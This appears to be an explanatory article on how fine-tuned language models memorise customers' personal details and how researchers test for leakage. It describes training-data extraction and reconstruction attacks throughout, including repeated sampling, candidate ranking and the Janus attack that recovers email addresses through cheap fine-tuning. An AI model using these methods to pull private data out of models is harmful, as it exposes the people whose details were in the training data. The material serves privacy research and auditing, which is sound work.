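# Memorisation of personal information by fine-tuned language models, and how automated detectors measure it

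## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to memorise a customer's details?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far, and generates text by choosing one word after another. Few companies train one from scratch. Most take a base model, which another organisation has already trained on a very large body of text, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as their own customer conversations. Those conversations contain personally identifiable information (PII), which is text that identifies a person alone or in combination with other details, such as a name, an email address or an order number tied to a customer. After fine-tuning, the model can sometimes reproduce one customer's details in its responses to someone else.

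Memorisation is a model's ability to produce or favour a detail because it was in the training data, beyond what the model could guess from general patterns. Leakage occurs when a memorised detail appears in the model's output. To find leaked details in large amounts of generated text, researchers use detectors, which are programs that mark spans of text as personal information. Many researchers also test how well differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of any one training record, keeps such details out of the output.

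### From a conversation to a training example

In *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021) built CustomerSim, a set of simulated support transcripts, because publishing real ones would expose real customers. Their program fills fixed templates with an invented customer's name, address, phone number, order number or tracking number, as the script requires. The researchers treat all of these details as sensitive.

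*Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Das, Kolling and colleagues, 2025) prints one of the dialogues. A customer writes to a support bot about a pot, ordered several days ago, that they can't track. When the bot asks for a full name and order number, the customer gives Patrick Schug and 843-58572-7002. The bot replies with the tracking number, AGZIM5T6KL. The name, order number and tracking number are each a sensitive span, the exact stretch of text that holds a personal detail.

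To make a training example, a script joins the turns into one long string, with a short label before each turn to mark the speaker. A tokeniser then cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Long numbers seldom survive whole: the tokeniser that Shi and colleagues chose would cut a secret such as 1234 into pieces like 12 and 34. At every position the model computes, from all the tokens before it, a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying together the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next gives the probability of the whole dialogue:

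p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Training works with the negative logarithm of this product, which is the loss. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token:

loss = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

A token the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum, and a token it gave a one-in-ten probability adds about 2.3 (in natural logarithms).

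The tracking number shows how memorisation affects the loss. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of its ten characters is one token and is equally likely to be any of 26 letters or ten digits, which gives about 3.7 quadrillion possible tracking numbers. A model that has learned the format perfectly, but nothing about this customer, has a loss of about 36 on the whole string, while one that gives each correct character a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 1. General knowledge of parcels or customers could not reduce the loss this much, because nothing else in the dialogue predicts the characters.

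Das and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with one to seven billion parameters, on CustomerSim. In all four, the sensitive tokens had much higher loss than the rest, especially in the first passes through the data. Shi and colleagues count only 18.3% of the dataset's tokens as sensitive. The average loss over all tokens therefore mostly reflects how well the model predicts template phrases like "What can I do for you?", and it can fall a long way before the model has memorised anyone's order number.

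Das and colleagues also compute how far the loss on a sensitive token falls between the base model and the fine-tuned one. This is closer to the definition of memorisation, but the loss also falls when the model learns the format. The base model spreads its probability over many formats, so learning that tracking numbers consist of ten capitals and digits lowers the loss for any tracking number. Only the part of the fall below 36 or so reflects this particular customer. A control model, fine-tuned on similar dialogues without this one, would show how low the loss gets from learning the format alone.

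### Which weights change, and which turns count

Fine-tuning reduces the loss by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. At each step, the training program takes a batch of dialogues, computes the gradient (the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest), and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model.

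LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method. It freezes the base model's weights and trains small added matrices. Where the base model has a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

in which B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that scales the effect of the addition. The rank r is usually between 4 and 32. For a square matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 16 adjusts about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The dialogues and the loss stay the same. A customer's details can still shape the result, only now through B and A.

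A company must also decide which turns the loss covers. Shi and colleagues sum it over every token of the dialogue, including the customer's words, and Das and colleagues also train on the full text, so their models are trained directly to produce customers' names and order numbers. Supervised fine-tuning of assistants usually applies the loss to less of the dialogue. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, define its loss over the assistant's response alone, with the user's message and the earlier turns supplied as context. Engineers call this loss masking because the program leaves the terms for all other tokens out of the sum.

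Masking the customer's turns affects the three details in the sample dialogue differently. The tracking number is in the bot's turn, so it enters the loss with or without masking. The name and order number are in the customer's turns, so with masking the model gets no direct training to generate them. But it is still trained to produce AGZIM5T6KL after a context that contains Patrick Schug and 843-58572-7002, which can link the tracking number to the customer. If the bot had repeated the name ("Thank you, Patrick"), that repetition would have entered the loss too. Personal details therefore still need to be removed from the data when masking is used, and results from a model trained on all turns may not apply to one trained only on replies.

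### Four origins of a detail in the output

Suppose a deployed support bot shows a stranger a name and a tracking number. The bot may have memorised them during fine-tuning, but they could also have ended up in its output in three other ways.

Personal details that a fine-tuned model produces may come from the base model's earlier training. Names of famous people are the clearest example, and Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, call this baseline leakage. To remove it, they discard every detail that the model could produce before fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this undercounts leaks. In their example, a private citizen of Ohio has the same name as the actor Jim Carrey, and a real leak about the citizen would not be counted because the base model can produce the actor's name.

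The bot may also have copied the details from the current conversation, or from a connected database or other tool. Lukas and colleagues give the example of an email that greets an unnamed person and then praises the homepage johndoe.com. A model can fill in the name from the web address without any private training data. In customer service, copying is often correct. A bot should look up Patrick Schug's tracking number and show it to him. If it shows the number to somebody else, the fault is in access control or in the model's judgement about what to share, and removing the number from the training data would not fix it.

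Fine-tuning can damage a model's judgement about when to share a personal detail. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 3,000 real customer-support conversations each, then tested them on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 scenarios in which a model has to decide whether sharing a detail suits the situation. Accuracy fell by 17.1% for GPT-4o mini and 18.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, relative to the same models before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems changed accuracy by only 1.7%. The details at risk were in the model's context when it answered, and Goel and colleagues distinguish this failure from the recovery of training data.

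Finally, the model may have invented the details. Once it has learned what a tracking number looks like, it will readily generate ten plausible characters that match no real parcel. Invented details that are short or common can match real ones by chance. Furukawa and Oprea point out that models assign high probability to common dates and places even when these are unrelated to the person in question, so a model may guess someone's city correctly without drawing on that person's record.

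In the best-known incident with a chatbot trained on private conversations, the chatbot copied its replies from a database of stored messages. The Seoul startup Scatter Lab launched Iruda (also written Lee Luda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on 23 December 2020 and suspended it on 12 January 2021, according to the interview *Lee Lu-da 2.0*. Kim (2021), in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, reported that its answers had included names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who used another of the company's apps. In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company 103.3 million won, about 92,900 US dollars. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an English account of the decision, the commission found that Scatter Lab had trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without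 deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It also found that the company had put about 100 million real messages from women in their twenties into a response database, and that Iruda replied by selecting one of them. Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, describes the same design. Training could affect which message Iruda selected, but the wording came from the database. The leaked personal details almost certainly did too, although this is inferred from the design, not from tracing any single leaked account number. Iruda 2.0, which followed in October 2022, generates its sentences with a model, as Lee reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, so a leak from that version could come from details memorised in the model's weights.

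### What a leakage test tries to recover

Lukas and colleagues distinguish three attacker goals by how much the attacker already knows. In all three, the attacker can send the model any prompt and read the probabilities of the next token, but cannot inspect the weights.

In extraction, the attacker has seen none of the training records and tries to collect as many real details as possible. The score is the share of distinct PII in the training data that appears in the attacker's list. The list can be no longer than the true number of details, so the attacker can't score well just by submitting a huge number of names. For CustomerSim, the attacker would prompt the model with little or nothing and check whether Patrick Schug appears among the names it generates.

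In reconstruction, the attacker has a particular dialogue with a detail blanked out, such as a tracking number, and must supply the exact missing string. Success reveals more than a name on its own would, because it connects the detail to a person and a situation.

In an inference attack, the attacker also gets a list of candidates, one of them correct, and only has to pick the right one. Random guessing from a list of 100 tracking numbers succeeds 1% of the time, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the list. For extraction, Lukas and colleagues include a similar baseline by defining the attacker's advantage as the success rate minus the best rate anyone could reach without access to the model.

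The simplest form of reconstruction is the true-prefix test, in which the tester prompts the model with the text that preceded a sensitive span in training and checks whether the model completes the span. For the sample dialogue, the prompt would be everything before the tracking number, and the test succeeds if the model outputs AGZIM5T6KL. Lukas and colleagues call this the TAB attack, after the key that accepts a suggestion on a predictive keyboard.

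The tester needs to check that the prefix does not already contain the answer. Here, the tracking number appears nowhere earlier in the dialogue, so the model cannot copy it from the prompt. If the tester had chosen a later turn in which the bot repeats the customer's name, the name would already be in the prompt and the test would not measure memorisation. Loss masking also affects which turns are suitable for testing. If the model was trained only on replies, it was not trained to predict the customer's turns, including the order number in them.

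The test gives the attacker exact text from a training record, which few real attackers have. Furukawa and Oprea therefore also tried weaker prompts, ranging from a summary of the person's situation to the name alone, and found that even limited context can substantially improve an attacker's chances. The test also withholds the text after the span, which could help an attacker. By using the text on both sides and ranking several candidates by how well each fit the whole passage, Lukas and colleagues correctly reconstructed up to ten times as many details as earlier attacks had.

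The result also depends on how the tester turns probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same completion. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, often from only the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling). The tester can repeat sampling as often as the budget allows.

Suppose that after the true prefix the model gives the correct first character, A, a probability of 0.4 and some other letter 0.5, then gives each of the nine remaining correct characters 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with the wrong letter every time, so the test records a failure to extract the tracking number. But each random draw has about a 15% chance of producing the complete number, and twenty draws have about a 97% chance of producing it at least once. The model has plainly memorised the number, so finding nothing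 with greedy decoding is weak evidence of safety.

Repeated sampling has a different problem, because it also collects details that the model invented. Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and drew about four million tokens from it in 15,000 queries, starting from an empty prompt. The output contained 23% of the distinct PII in the training data. But the share of generated details that occurred in that data fell from 50% after the first 500,000 tokens to 30% at the end.

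Furukawa and Oprea deal with lucky guesses by comparing each candidate's probability after a prompt about the person with its probability after a generic prompt such as "The date of birth is". A date that is likely after both prompts loses its advantage. The length of the span matters as much. If a model picked days of the year at random, a thousand draws would include any given customer's birthday about 94% of the time, so a hit on a birthday is almost no evidence of memorisation. A hit on a ten-character tracking number in the same thousand draws is close to proof, provided the number was not in the prompt or in a database the model could access.

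## Why does fine-tuning store names and order numbers?

A model fine-tuned on support dialogues first learns what the dialogues have in common. After that, it can lower its loss only by storing what is unique to each one. It learns in this order because of how training combines gradients.

In a batch of 16 dialogues, for example, nearly all contain a greeting, a request for the customer's name and a request for an order number. The gradients for these phrases point in much the same direction, so they add up, and the model soon predicts the phrases well. The tracking number AGZIM5T6KL occurs in only one dialogue, so its gradient is one contribution among 16, and the next batch, which contains other tracking numbers, partly undoes the change.

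The gradient from a token shrinks as the model assigns the correct token a higher probability p, roughly in proportion to 1 − p. A template word at p = 0.99 therefore contributes about a hundredth as much gradient as a tracking-number character at p = 1/36. Once the model has learned the templates, most of the remaining gradient comes from names, order numbers and tracking numbers. These are the same on every pass through the data, so each pass can make the correct characters a little more probable after the specific text that precedes them.

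Das and colleagues saw this pattern when they fully fine-tuned models on CustomerSim. For about five passes, the models got better at predicting the non-sensitive tokens of unseen dialogues. Then they stopped improving and eventually got worse, while the loss on sensitive training tokens kept falling.

A model can predict some details without storing them. If a customer types an order number and the bot repeats it, the model can learn to copy the number from the customer's message. It can't copy a tracking number that first appears in the bot's reply, so it has to store that number to predict it.

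### How much room do the secrets need?

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A random digit holds log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so a 12-digit order number such as 843-58572-7002 holds about 40. A character drawn from 26 letters and ten digits holds log₂ 36, or about 5.17 bits, so a ten-character tracking number holds about 52. (This is the loss of 36 from the earlier example, converted from natural logarithms to base 2.) If each of 5,000 dialogues contains one of each, the total is

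5,000 × (40 + 52) = 460,000 bits,

or about 57 kilobytes. Names are cheaper to store because they are more predictable. A name drawn evenly from 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames holds only about 20 bits.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much a model can store by training small GPT-style models from scratch on random tokens. Random tokens contain no pattern to learn, so any improvement over random guessing had to come from storage. As the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a LoRA adapter with 5.6 million parameters could hold about 20 million bits, and the 460,000 bits of order and tracking numbers would take up 2.3% of that capacity.

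That estimate did not cover adapters, which affect the output only through a frozen base model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on adapters and found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a very small base model, and 2.0 to 2.5 for the smallest adapters on two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Even at 2 bits per parameter, the secrets would fill only about 4% of the 5.6-million-parameter adapter's capacity.

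One of their runs is close in size to the customer-service case. An adapter with 550,000 parameters, a tenth as many as in the example, stored 98% of 800 random sequences, or about 550,000 bits. But this took about 160 passes through the data, at a learning rate 30 times the one Tan and colleagues used for ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter therefore has more than enough capacity to store every order number in a dataset of this size, and how many it stores depends mostly on how it is trained.

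Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. Models given little data memorised it, and they began to generalise only when the dataset exceeded their capacity. This suggests that memorisation comes before generalisation, but the comparison is between datasets of different sizes, whereas the account above concerns successive stages of one training run. A fine-tuned model also starts with general knowledge of language. For a company with a few thousand dialogues, the result means that the model will not have to discard individual details for lack of capacity.

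The training method also affects how much a model memorises. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the secret as the correct answer. Tan and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for correct answers it generates itself, using secret codes that appeared only as answers. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits of two-digit codes and 60% of those of eight-digit codes. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never generated the right code, so training had almost nothing to reinforce.

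### Comparing a model with one trained on the other half

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, obtain a control model by splitting the dataset into two random halves and training one model on each, with the same settings. For a record in the first half, the model trained on the second half serves as the control. Their score, the target reference advantage (TRA), is the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities over the n tokens of a sensitive span:

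TRA = (1/n) · Σ [log p_target(xₜ | x before t) − log p_reference(xₜ | x before t)]

Suppose the target model gives each character of AGZIM5T6KL a probability of 0.9. The reference model has learned the format from other dialogues but was not trained on this number, so it gives each character a probability of 1/36. The score is log 0.9 − log(1/36), or about 3.5. The score is zero for a template phrase that both models predict equally well. Unlike a comparison with the base model, TRA does not count learning the format as memorisation.

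Averaged over many random splits, TRA equals the effect of including the record in training. A single pair of models gives a noisier estimate. A company using TRA should split its data by customer, so that each person's details are in one half only. If Patrick Schug had contacted support twice and his dialogues fell into different halves, both models could memorise his name and TRA would not detect it.

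The study used three datasets. One contains real student essays in which the publishers had replaced personal details with substitutes of the same type. Another, APEX, contains files on invented job applicants, and the model must pick out each applicant's email address, phone number and postal address. The third, MedCase, pairs published medical cases with invented patient identifiers, and the model must give the diagnosis. To test for memorisation in APEX and MedCase, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues removed the file or case from the prompt so the model could not copy the answer.

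The paper summarises most results by how well TRA and three other scores separated spans a model had trained on from spans it had not, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). It also turns TRA into a training penalty meant to reduce memorisation.

### What makes memorisation grow?

Longer training greatly increased memorisation. Developers usually keep the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) with the lowest loss on validation data, which they hold out from training. In the experiments, memorisation kept rising after that checkpoint and levelled off at about ten times as many passes through the training data as the checkpoint had taken. In 35 matched comparisons on job applicants' files, the lowest-loss checkpoints gave secrets from the training data on average 2.6 times the probability they gave unseen ones. After longer training, the ratio was 112.

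Stopping training at the lowest validation loss was less effective at limiting memorisation on the essays than on APEX. In APEX, the model only has to produce the personal details, and memorisation stayed flat until the validation loss reached its minimum. In the essays, the model also has to predict thousands of ordinary words, which determine when the validation loss stops falling. By then, the model had been memorising email addresses and phone numbers since the start of training.

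Like the essays, support dialogues consist mostly of tokens from templates. Das and colleagues found that the best checkpoint on CustomerSim depends on which test tokens the loss covers. The best checkpoints for their four models came after 4, 2, 2 and 2 passes when the loss covered all test tokens, and after 5, 6, 5 and 6 when it covered only non-sensitive ones. The loss on non-sensitive tokens is a better measure of how well the bot writes, but using it to decide when to stop means training three of the four models on each customer's details at least twice as many times.

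Models also memorised more about each record when they were trained on fewer records. In the job-applicant experiments with extended training, the ratio between trained and unseen secrets fell from about 5,500 with 20 applicants to 2.7 with 2,198. On the essays and job applicants' files, small datasets did not generally need more passes to reach the lowest validation loss, so extra passes do not seem to explain the difference. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that each record in a small dataset receives a larger share of the updates, and that a small dataset has less shared structure to learn.

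Higher learning rates, which make each update larger, increased memorisation in 14 of 15 series of runs. Further training does not fully explain the increase, because on MedCase and the essays, models trained at higher rates generally memorised more even at the same training loss, although the difference was smaller under TRA than under the raw probability of the secret. The researchers could not explain this, but they guess that a large update records more of an example before updates from other examples erase it.

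The clearest support for the shared-then-specific account is an experiment that varied only how predictable the secrets were. Each applicant received a portal number calculated from six facts in the file, but the file never stated the rule. The rules ranged from a small lookup table to a weighted sum of all six facts that wrapped around at 10,000. Models learned the easiest rule well enough to apply it to new applicants, and had memorised almost nothing at their lowest validation loss. They never learned the four harder rules, and memorised more of those portal numbers. After long training, models of two of the three sizes could reproduce 15 to 20% of the numbers under the second-hardest rule from the applicant's name and application ID alone. Models trained on the other half of the data reproduced none.

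An addition task used by Tan and colleagues gives similar evidence. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 sums stored only about 193 bits specific to those sums, or about a tenth of a bit per sum, because the model could work out the answers. If an order number contains the date of purchase, the model could predict the date from context but would have to store the remaining digits.

Fine-tuned models can be especially likely to memorise rare records. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed 20 questions about an applicant's "favourite number", a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file, into about 2,000 ordinary examples. When they trained a model on the 20 questions alone, the validation loss stopped improving after one pass, so training stopped. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept the loss falling for about ten passes, so the model saw the 20 questions about ten times. The smaller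 of two models reproduced the exact number seven times as often after training on the mixture as after training on the questions alone, and the larger one twice as often.

The size of this effect varied widely between runs. A related experiment mixed medical cases into a different majority task. There, the effect disappeared in models with one and eight billion parameters, which mastered the majority task within one or two passes through the training data. A company that uses a large model and stops training that early might therefore not see the effect.

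Model size had no consistent effect at the lowest validation loss. Larger models memorised more on MedCase. On the essays, the largest model memorised the most when all sizes used the same learning rate, but when it was trained with a lower rate, it memorised less than the smallest model. After extended training, larger models generally memorised more. Most of these experiments used models of 70 million to one billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the effect of size among today's much larger models.

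### Can a model memorise details that appear only in its input?

In the experiments above, the sensitive detail was usually part of the text the model had to produce. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies details that appear only in the input and have no use in the task. For example, a support bot that sorts messages into "refund" and "delivery" reads customers' names but never needs to write them.

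The researchers used three datasets. The model had to identify the document type of about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, extract five medical fields from 2,553 German pathology reports, and write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge letters. The researchers had masked personal details in the follow-up plans. They fine-tuned mainly Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, with LoRA on a compressed copy of the base model. Then they ran the true-prefix test with the 50 tokens before each name, and an easier version that also supplied the name's first letter.

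Szep and colleagues conclude that models memorise details seen only in inputs. Fine-tuning made the names in the discharge letters much more probable. In one run, the number of correct completions in the easier test rose from 25 to 91, but the 91 completions contained only 15 different names, the same number as the base model's. Over five runs, the fine-tuned models averaged 46 correct completions and 14 different names. In the ordinary true-prefix test, they averaged less than one. On the financial documents, the share of details recovered rose only from 10.0% to 11.3%.

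These results are weak evidence for memorisation of input-only names, because the rise in probability could come partly from learning where names occur in a German hospital letter and what they look like. Comparison with a control model fine-tuned on other letters would test this. Szep and colleagues also do not state whether the loss covered the input. If it did, they trained the model directly to predict the names, even though the task did not require them. If it did not, the names could affect the weights only by helping the model predict the answer, and a patient's name seldom helps predict a follow-up plan.

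Other factors, including language, had moderate effects. Extraction rates on the financial documents were 3 to 4 percentage points higher in English and Spanish than in German, Italian and Swedish. Part of that gap may already have existed in the base model, because the rates include any details it could have produced correctly without fine-tuning.

Raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 64 increased the trainable parameters from 5.6 million to 45.1 million. With 32 samples per prompt, the total number of correct completions stayed at 849, while the number of different names rose from 165 to 199. If limited capacity had been restricting memorisation, an eightfold increase should have made a larger difference. This fits the bits calculation, in which the smaller adapter already had far more capacity than it needed.

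### Does repetition matter?

Szep and colleagues also compared how often each personal detail occurred in the discharge letters with how often the model produced it. Frequency explained less than 24% of the variation. Names in letter headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the learning rate was ten times higher. The researchers suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency.

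By contrast, earlier work by Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) found that memorisation increases with duplication. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) and Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) reduced memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite all three papers in their literature review.

The planted codes of Tan and colleagues offer a more controlled test, because each code was random and belonged to one fixed question. An eight-digit code holds 26.4 bits. After three passes through the data, the model had stored an average of 4.5 bits of each code that appeared once, 18.9 bits of each that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of each that appeared 16 times. For a code with the average number of bits stored, the model's chance of producing it correctly would be about 1 in 4 million after one appearance, 1 in 180 after four and 1 in 6 after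 16.

Repetition also matters when models are trained to hold as many facts as they can. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li on synthetic biographies. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of repetition. Duplicate removal deals with whole passages, and Tan and colleagues repeated the same question with the same answer. In both cases, each repetition strengthens the link between one context and its continuation. A doctor's surname that appears in 500 different letters has many contexts, and none of them necessarily becomes a reliable cue for the name.

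Szep and colleagues also defined success loosely for this comparison. They supplied the first letter and counted a match with any name in the dataset, even if it was the wrong name for that prompt. The base model matched 3,974 different names this way before any fine-tuning. That many guesses would obscure a link between frequency and memorisation. The comparison also comes from a single training run.

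The header names are harder to explain, since a letterhead does repeat in much the same context. The loss may not have covered the input, in which case even thousands of repetitions would not have directly trained the model to produce those names.

For order numbers, the evidence from the planted codes is more relevant. An order number usually appears in only one or a few dialogues, so most of its repetition comes from passes through the dataset. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, a code that appeared four times in the dataset was shown to the model 12 times over three passes. A company that trains for 12 passes also shows the model every order number 12 times, even after removing all duplicates. The cases differ because the extra passes repeat the other dialogues too, but the number of passes is probably a better guide to the risk than the number of copies.

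### Fine-tuning can revive older details

A base model can learn a person's email address during its original training and later seem to lose it as it learns other material, a process called catastrophic forgetting. *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can bring such details back.

In Chen and colleagues' attack, the attacker fine-tunes the base model on a few real pairs of names and personal details from its training data, then asks it for other people's details. Using ten examples and the fine-tuning service that OpenAI had opened in August 2023, they recovered nearly 70% of the email addresses they sought from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They estimated that such an attack costs under 20 dollars.

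To find out why it worked, they examined GPT-2, whose internals they could inspect. Forgetting had mainly reduced the model's ability to produce the details. It had changed how the model represented the pairs mostly in the last layer, and most earlier layers still held much of the information. Fine-tuning on a few pairs of the same type rebuilt the last layer's representation of other pairs too.

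The model may have inferred some of the recovered email addresses rather than memorised them. Many companies base email addresses on employees' names, as in the paper's example of John Smith and jsmith1@enron.com, so a model could learn the pattern from ten examples. In the GPT-2 experiments, the attack recovered up to 35% of email addresses from Enron's archive but only 2% of social security numbers from another dataset. The datasets differ, but one would expect this gap if the model inferred some of the addresses.

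The attack was deliberate, and it worked best with real details from the base model's training data. Ordinary support dialogues are a less efficient trigger, though they do train a model to produce a customer's details after a name. If they revive any details, a leakage test could wrongly count those details as learned in fine-tuning. The filter that Lukas and colleagues used for baseline leakage would not remove them, because the base model could not produce them before fine-tuning. A control model fine-tuned on other customers' dialogues would be more likely to expose the error, since it could revive the same details without having seen the customer's record.

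## What has been recovered from models trained on dialogue?

Researchers have recovered bookings, home cities and email addresses from models fine-tuned on conversations with invented customers. The success rates depend heavily on how success was defined and how much the tester knew beforehand. Two studies from 2026, one on booking bots and one on medical and legal chatbots, give the most detailed measurements.

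### The record a booking bot keeps

A booking bot tracks what the customer wants in a structured record called the dialogue state. Once a customer has asked for a table for three at Casa Mono at 19:00 and left a phone number, the state might read

Restaurant (name=Casa Mono, time=19:00, people=3, phone=123456)

Each entry in the record has a slot, such as time, and a value, such as 19:00. The bot writes the record as text, a program uses it to search a database, and the bot then composes its reply from the results. Customers normally see only the reply.

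The database search depends on the dialogue state, a record that repeats the customer's details, so the model is trained to produce it. Each turn of a dialogue becomes one training example, with the conversation so far as context, and the loss covers the state, the bot's next action and its reply. The customer's details therefore enter the loss through the state, even if the customer's own words are left out.

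Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, tested whether a model would reproduce these records without the conversations behind them. They used LoRA to fine-tune Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MultiWOZ, a public collection of 8,438 dialogues about restaurant, hotel, train and other bookings. Crowd-workers wrote the dialogues, according to *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022), so they contain no real customers' plans.

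In the test without a hint, the prompt was only the short phrase that introduces a state. The most probable continuation was an empty state, so Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 samples instead. Plain sampling produced 336 correct states, about 14% of the distinct states in the output. Of the distinct values, 15% were correct. They then ranked the output by its probability under the model and kept the top 100. Across several sampling methods, the best precision in these shortlists was 67% for single values and 26% for whole states. Their own ranking method, which penalises text that is probable in any context, reached 76% for values and 42% for states.

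When the prompt also contained part of a state from the training data, such as a restaurant's name, the best precision was 100% for values and over 70% for whole states. An outsider might get this partial information from a debugging log or by learning some of a person's travel plans.

These percentages are weaker evidence about individual customers than they appear to be. A value counted as correct if it occurred anywhere in the training data, and a state counted if it matched all or part of any training state. One recovered state was a train on Friday for two people. Seven days and, say, eight party sizes make only 56 combinations, and a dataset of this size probably contains nearly all of them. Without a hint, the correct states averaged about two entries, and one restaurant, the Yippee Noodle Bar, came up hundreds of times. Zhang and colleagues also pooled all the slots, so 67% is not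 the precision for phone numbers. They report no comparison with the base model or a control model, so it is unclear how many of the hits a model could produce after learning only what bookings usually look like.

### Why whole bookings are harder to recover

With the booking bot, precision for whole states fell as the hint grew, and rose again only once the hint exceeded six entries. Earlier research, by contrast, had found that more context makes memorised text easier to extract. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to two properties of booking dialogues.

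One factor is repetition across turns. The dialogue state accumulates the customer's requests, so in a ten-turn dialogue a request for a cheap restaurant in the first turn appears in all ten states unless the customer changes it, while a phone number given in the last turn appears only once. The model memorises a string more strongly the more often it appears, as Tan and colleagues also found with planted codes. When the hint is long, the model only has to supply the late part of the state, which was repeated least in training. Consistent with this, the correct states that Zhang and colleagues recovered with longer hints had occurred fewer times in the training data.

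One beginning can also have many valid continuations. Suppose twenty customers booked a table at Pizza Hut, each at a different time. Even a model that had stored all twenty bookings would have to divide its probability among them, giving each time about 5%. In normal use the conversation determines which time to write, but the tester has left it out. As the hints grew, the correct slot ranked first in 70% of cases, up from 40%. The correct value ranked first only 20 to 30% of the time, although it moved into the top five more often.

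The evidence that repetition contributes to memorisation is correlational, because Zhang and colleagues did not retrain the bot without the repetition. They propose a design that would test this, in which each turn's record holds only what the customer has just added.

### Copying a detail or storing it

Nearly every value in a dialogue state appears earlier in the conversation, so the booking bot could get it right during training by copying it. This is another reason to doubt that the bot had stored much about individuals.

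In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to label bank customers' queries by purpose. Among about 10,000 training examples they placed 64 canaries, which are invented secrets used to measure whether a model later reproduces them. Each canary was a query with an invented customer name and a random four-digit reference code, and the model had to give both in its answer. The researchers made two versions of the training data, one with the code in both the query and the answer, and one with the code blanked out of the query so that it appeared only in the answer.

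The researchers then hid the code from the query and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. When the code had been visible in the query during training, the correct one had a median rank no better than about 4,350th after 64 appearances, compared with about 5,000th for random ordering. When the code had appeared only in the answer, its median rank was first after 16 appearances. The models trained on visible codes had learned to copy the code from the query, and when the researchers put a different code there, the models repeated that one every time.

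This suggests that many of the values recovered from the booking bot came from general patterns, such as which restaurants people book most, and not from stored links to particular dialogues, though the experiments differ too much to settle the question. For a support bot, this means that a tracking number in the bot's reply is at much less risk if the training example also shows the database result the bot took it from.

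Timing also made a large difference. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared canaries that each appeared eight times, only in the answer, but at different stages of training. With a constant learning rate, the correct code had a median rank of about 780th if its appearances fell in the first fifth of training, and first if they fell in the last fifth. When the learning rate shrank towards the end, the model instead barely memorised the late canaries. Two customers with equally sensitive records can therefore face very different risks, depending on where shuffling places their records in the training order.

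### Medical and legal chats with invented identities

Furukawa and Oprea wanted to know whether someone could recover a named person's details, which is harder than producing any detail that occurs in the data. They started with real medical and legal questions posted on Reddit, along with the answers. A language model extended each question and answer into a conversation of several turns and added an invented person's name, date of birth, email address, city and other details. Each invented person appeared in an average of about 2.7 medical or 2.5 legal conversations, with a consistent age, background and history. Because the details were invented, the base model could not have learned them before fine-tuning.

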